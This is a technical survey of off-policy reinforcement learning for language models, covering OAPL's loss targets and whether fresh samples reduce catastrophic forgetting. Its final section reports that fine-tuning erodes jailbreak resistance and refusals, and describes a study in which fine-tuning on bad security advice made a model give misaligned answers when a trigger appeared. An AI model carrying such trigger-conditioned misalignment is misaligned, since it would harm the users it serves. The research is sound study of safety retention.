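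Bartoldson and colleagues also varied how often the trainer chose recent chains instead of choosing by reward. When it chose recent chains 40% of the time, a small summarization model won 67% of its comparisons. At 50% and 60%, the model won 82% and 80%. They conclude that updates close to on-policy are the most effective, but that a moderate share of older chains does little harm. This result and AGRO's slower progress on replayed chains are evidence that fresh chains improve a model more per update, even when the loss can in theory be used with any chain. OAPL's results show that a system can train without fresh chains, which matters most when sampling is slow.

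### What the loss actually aims at

Sakhi and colleagues worked out where OAPL's loss leads when the learner can't meet all its targets. Let $\rho(y)$ be the final policy's probability of a chain divided by the sampler's, and let $A(y)$ be the chain's advantage, averaged over the groups in which it could appear. With unlimited data, the best compromise satisfies

$$\log \rho(y) + \tau\,\rho(y) = \frac{A(y)}{\beta},$$

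where $\tau$ is the same for every chain and has whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for $\rho$ requires the Lambert W function, the inverse of $we^w$, so they call the result a Lambert target. There are three regimes, depending on the sampler's average of $e^{A/\beta}$:

- **Above 1.** The targets are too high overall and $\tau$ is positive. Each ratio stays below $e^{A/\beta}$, with the largest advantages held back the most. Sakhi and colleagues call this regime pessimistic, in the sense of cautious.
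- **Exactly 1.** Here $\tau$ is zero and the ratio is $e^{A/\beta}$, as in OAPL's derivation. A small error in the baseline is enough to leave this regime.
- **Below 1.** Now $\tau$ is negative and each ratio is above $e^{A/\beta}$. A small error in an advantage can change the target a great deal, and Sakhi and colleagues expect the model's outputs to lose their variety.

Adding a constant $b$ to every advantage multiplies the average by $e^{b/\beta}$, so changing the baseline changes the loss's target policy, unlike in on-policy REINFORCE.

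OAPL with a single temperature falls into the third regime whenever groups are finite and rewards vary. Within each group, $e^{(r-\hat V)/\beta}$ averages exactly 1, but because $\hat V$ varies from group to group, averaging the advantages before taking the exponential gives a smaller number. Using a higher temperature for the value than for the loss moves the target into the first regime by bringing the value estimate closer to the group's average reward. According to Sakhi and colleagues, this is why using two temperatures works.

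The size of these effects is easiest to see in numbers. Here are the targets that the equation gives for a problem the sampler solves 25% of the time, with groups of eight and a temperature of 1:

| Baseline | $\tau$ | Correct chains | Wrong chains | Target success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value $V^*$ | 0 | × 1.90 | × 0.70 | 47.5% |
| OAPL's estimate | −0.01 | × 1.77 | × 0.74 | 44.1% |
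| Group average | 0.07 | × 1.71 | × 0.76 | 42.8% |
| Group average minus $\beta$ | 1.02 | × 1.34 | × 0.89 | 33.5% |

OAPL's estimate gives a lower target success rate than the exact value does, even though it is in the supposedly aggressive regime. A correct chain raises the value estimate of its own group, which narrows the gap between correct and wrong advantages from 1 to 0.85. The target is aggressive only relative to those smaller advantages. Kimi K2's loss uses the group average as its baseline, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that losses of this type generally miss the KL-regularized optimum.

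### The fix and its tests

The last row of the table shows Sakhi and colleagues' fix, which needs only one temperature. They replace OAPL's advantage with $r_i - \bar r + \beta$, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and prove that $\tau$ is then always at least 1.

They compared it with OAPL on Qwen3-8B, using mathematics problems, four chains per problem and at most 4,096 tokens per chain. With a delay of 32 updates, training with the fix was stable at temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL became unstable at low temperatures and its entropy collapsed. With delays of 32, 128 and 256 updates, training with the fix was again more stable than with OAPL and reached higher rewards.

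In these tests, however, OAPL used the same temperature for the value estimate as for the loss. Suppose one chain in four is correct and the temperature is 0.001. The value estimate is then 0.999, so the correct chain has an advantage of about 0.001 and each wrong chain about −0.999. Training does almost nothing except lower the probability of old wrong chains. With a temperature of 1 for the value, as in Ritter and colleagues' experiments, the estimate would be 0.357. Brantley and colleagues had already warned that a temperature below 1/8 may make the value estimate too high.

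The badly placed baseline may explain the collapses better than the Lambert targets do. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a temperature of 0.001, the baselines in the table all lead to practically the same target, a policy that nearly always solves the problem and keeps its correct chains in their old proportions. The path to that target differs because the baseline determines how strongly each update changes the probability of wrong chains.

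The fix puts the baseline slightly below the average reward. Arnal and colleagues recommend the same for AsymRE based on a different theory, which is a good reason to take the fix seriously. But OAPL's published settings put the baseline above the average, and training was still stable for 418 updates, probably because the squared penalty stops the probability of wrong chains from falling indefinitely. Sakhi and colleagues didn't test those settings, so their experiments don't show whether the fix improves on OAPL as Ritter and colleagues used it.

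## What fresh samples do to forgetting

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. Several experiments suggest that on-policy training causes less forgetting. Some compare a model's own samples with text from other models, while others compare fresh samples with samples the model generated earlier. Only the second kind can show whether the age of the samples matters.

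### Own samples against outside text

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or fine-tuning on correct solutions. The mathematics solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry solutions from GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between accuracy on the new task and scores on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while fine-tuning to the same accuracy lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

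GRPO differs from fine-tuning both in using fresh samples and in learning from wrong answers. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Fresh samples from the model | Fixed text from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 REINFORCE | ordinary fine-tuning |
| Correct and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE, which is filtered self-training with new samples for every update, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which trains on pairs of correct and wrong answers, caused about as much as fine-tuning. So learning from wrong answers did not protect the model. But no method in the table trains on the model's own old samples, so GRPO may have caused less forgetting because its samples were fresh or just because the model wrote them.

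### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best one was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the trained one and $x$ a prompt from the new task. Computing it requires no data from the tasks the model might forget.

The most thorough test used a small network that classified images of clothes and handwritten digits. Any digit with the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as an 8. Further training on digits made the network forget clothes. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

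They then controlled the distance directly by choosing, among all correct ways to label the digits, the one closest to the starting network. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. So, at least in this small network, the final policy mattered more than how fresh the samples were.

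Two replications found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning. *GFT* (2026) found that fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B furthest from its starting point and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO kept the model close to that point. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning on science questions preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's skills, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

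### Why a model's own samples lead to nearby solutions

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers. The starting model gives answer A 40% of the time, answer B 4% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Of all the policies that are always correct, the closest one keeps A and B in their old proportions, 91% to 9%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $-\log 0.44 \approx 0.82$. If someone else's training text contains only answer B, fine-tuning pushes the model towards always giving B, at a distance of $-\log 0.04 \approx 3.2$. Both policies are equally accurate. (These distances are $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, because the version that predicts forgetting is infinite for a model that never gives a wrong answer.)

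On-policy training ends up near the closer policy because the model mostly writes A, so most of the reward goes to A. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the policy gradient converges to the closest correct policy, assuming among other things that each update fits the correct samples almost exactly. A single gradient step doesn't fit them that closely. In a model with one logit per answer, A's logit initially rises ten times as fast as B's, so A gradually replaces B, but a policy that always gives A is still only 0.92 away.

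By the same argument, a model's own old samples should in theory protect its skills as well as fresh ones do. Sampling once from the starting model and removing the wrong answers, as in ReST-EM's E-step, leaves A and B at exactly 91% and 9%. A model that fitted those samples perfectly would be at the closest solution.

### How fresh the samples need to be

They don't seem to in practice. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and number puzzles. They compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and with fine-tuning on correct answers that the starting model had written. These are the average losses on tasks outside training, in percentage points:

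| Model and trained task | Larger model's answers | Own old answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, puzzles | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, puzzles | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Fine-tuning on the model's own old answers caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on the larger model's answers in only three of the six cases. GRPO did far better than both, but it differs from fine-tuning in other ways besides using fresh samples.

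Chen and colleagues tested freshness more directly by keeping the fine-tuning but having the current model write new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts). They trained two Qwen models on instruction following and general knowledge. Accuracy on the trained task matched or beat that from fine-tuning on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. If these runs kept up to five correct answers per prompt, as the runs on old answers did, an epoch took up to about 500 updates. Samples can therefore be rather stale, perhaps as stale as OAPL's, without causing much forgetting. However, writing new answers also avoids training on the same text twice, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

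Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes an even simpler test. The company sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on all of them, right or wrong. On average, the first update should change nothing, because the data come from the model's own distribution. But instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The company's explanation is that each finite batch differs from that distribution by chance, so the first update moves the model slightly and the stored samples are off-policy from then on. The explanation is plausible, but the post reports no run with regenerated samples, which would also vary by chance.

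Old samples can still protect a model if they cover the skills it might lose. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% of the data replaced by chat answers the original model had written, the score fell only to 79%. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that penalizing a model for moving away from its old version on self-generated text nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models with little spare capacity.

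In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model with extra information scores the model's own attempts. Results on forgetting are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports less forgetting than with fine-tuning on fixed samples from the copy, though those samples also came from a different prompt. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tested the same method and found that it did not prevent forgetting and could collapse on unfamiliar tasks.

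### Old skills and new skills as two peaks

Chen and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to the direction of the KL divergence it minimizes. Fine-tuning penalizes a model for giving low probability to the training text, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty discourages it from writing text that the best policy would rarely write.

They illustrate this with a toy model of two bell curves, one for old skills and one for the new task. Fine-tuning stretches the new curve towards the target and takes probability from the old one, whose overlap with the original skills falls by 0.12. Reinforcement learning moves the new curve and leaves the old one largely intact. With only one curve, reinforcement learning forgets more than fine-tuning, as the overlap falls by 0.70 compared with 0.64. Reinforcement learning also starts to forget in the two-curve model when the new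 task is far from anything the model already does.

The toy model has no prompts, so old and new skills compete directly for probability. In a language model, making an answer to a chemistry question more likely doesn't directly make answers to a programming question less likely. Training on one affects the other only through shared weights, which the toy model leaves out.

Other experiments by Chen and colleagues support the narrower claim that the samples matter more than the rest of the algorithm. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Plain REINFORCE without a baseline also caused little forgetting. After training on general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.1 points on other tasks with REINFORCE and lost 38.5 with fine-tuning.

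### A lower learning rate removes much of the gap

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran Chen and colleagues' experiments. The original fine-tuning settings used learning rates 10 to 20 times GRPO's. Joshi and colleagues lowered the learning rate and the batch size and kept the larger model's answers as training text. Each cell shows the change on the trained task, then the average change on the others, in points:

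| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning, original settings | Fine-tuning, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

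Most of the forgetting disappeared without any on-policy samples. GRPO still preserved the smaller model's skills better, by about three points.

Joshi and colleagues also tested SDFT, an on-policy self-distillation method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), on Qwen2.5 7B. They chose each method's settings based on the sum of its gain on the new task and its change elsewhere. On bar exam questions, SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. On chemistry, SDFT gained slightly more than fine-tuning (37.0 points versus 34.6) but also lost more (3.2 versus 1.4). SDFT's main advantage was that it worked across a wider range of learning rates.

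In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) make the cleanest comparison of a model's own samples with outside text. They trained a small Llama model to match a larger one's token probabilities, and varied which of the two wrote the chains. Whichever model wrote the chains, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵. On a number puzzle, the larger model's chains usually caused slightly less forgetting at the same learning rate, but the small model's own chains helped it solve harder versions of the puzzle.

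These results are good evidence that fresh samples aren't necessary for avoiding forgetting. They are weaker evidence against the idea that distance from the starting model matters, since a lower learning rate probably also reduces that distance. They also don't fully explain the gap in *RL's Razor*, where the fine-tuning runs already included learning rates down to 10⁻⁵.

### Where distance fails to predict forgetting

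Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Their KL values are presumably totals over whole outputs, which would make tasks with long and short answers hard to compare. But KL divergence also failed to predict forgetting within a single task. When Llama 3.2 1B trained on general knowledge, using its own old answers led to a smaller KL divergence than using the larger model's answers (39.3 versus 48.4), but more forgetting.

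In a small study, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a fine-tuned model and a model trained with on-policy distillation moved almost the same distance by another measure (0.01093 and 0.01092). The fine-tuned model retained 83% of its earlier performance, and the distilled model retained 95%. A model trained with reinforcement learning moved 0.01098, so this measure may be too coarse to distinguish the models.

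The kind of text may also matter. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting mainly to tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions, which are common in outside text and rare in the model's own samples. Leaving these tokens out of the update nearly eliminated forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, which presumably assigned those solutions higher probability to begin with.

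### Retained safety behaviour

Safety training can also wear off during later training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that reward scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as models moved away from their starting point, though the scores of larger models fell less.

On-policy training doesn't reliably prevent this. Joshi and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and refusal of harmful requests, where higher scores are better:

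| Trained task | Jailbreaks, fine-tuning | Jailbreaks, SDFT | Refusals, fine-tuning | Refusals, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 21.5 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Chemistry | 18.0 | 13.4 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| Tool use | 17.6 | 15.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Bar exam | 10.7 | 11.8 | 65.2 | 70.9 |

Every score fell, and SDFT did better than fine-tuning in only half of the comparisons.

Fresh samples seem more useful when safety is the goal of training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to respond consistently to contrasting versions of a prompt. Training on the model's current responses matched or beat fine-tuning on targets generated once in advance, across three model families and tests of flattery, jailbreaks and safety warnings. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports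 that on-policy safety training preserved reasoning better than comparable off-policy methods.

The source of the training text can matter even when none of it is fresh. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on bad security advice, with prompts that presented the advice as teaching material. When the prompt contained a trigger, up to 29.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a question were misaligned if Qwen3-32B had written the advice, compared with none if GPT-4.1 had written it. Without the educational framing, however, GPT-4.1's own bad advice produced more misalignment than Qwen's.
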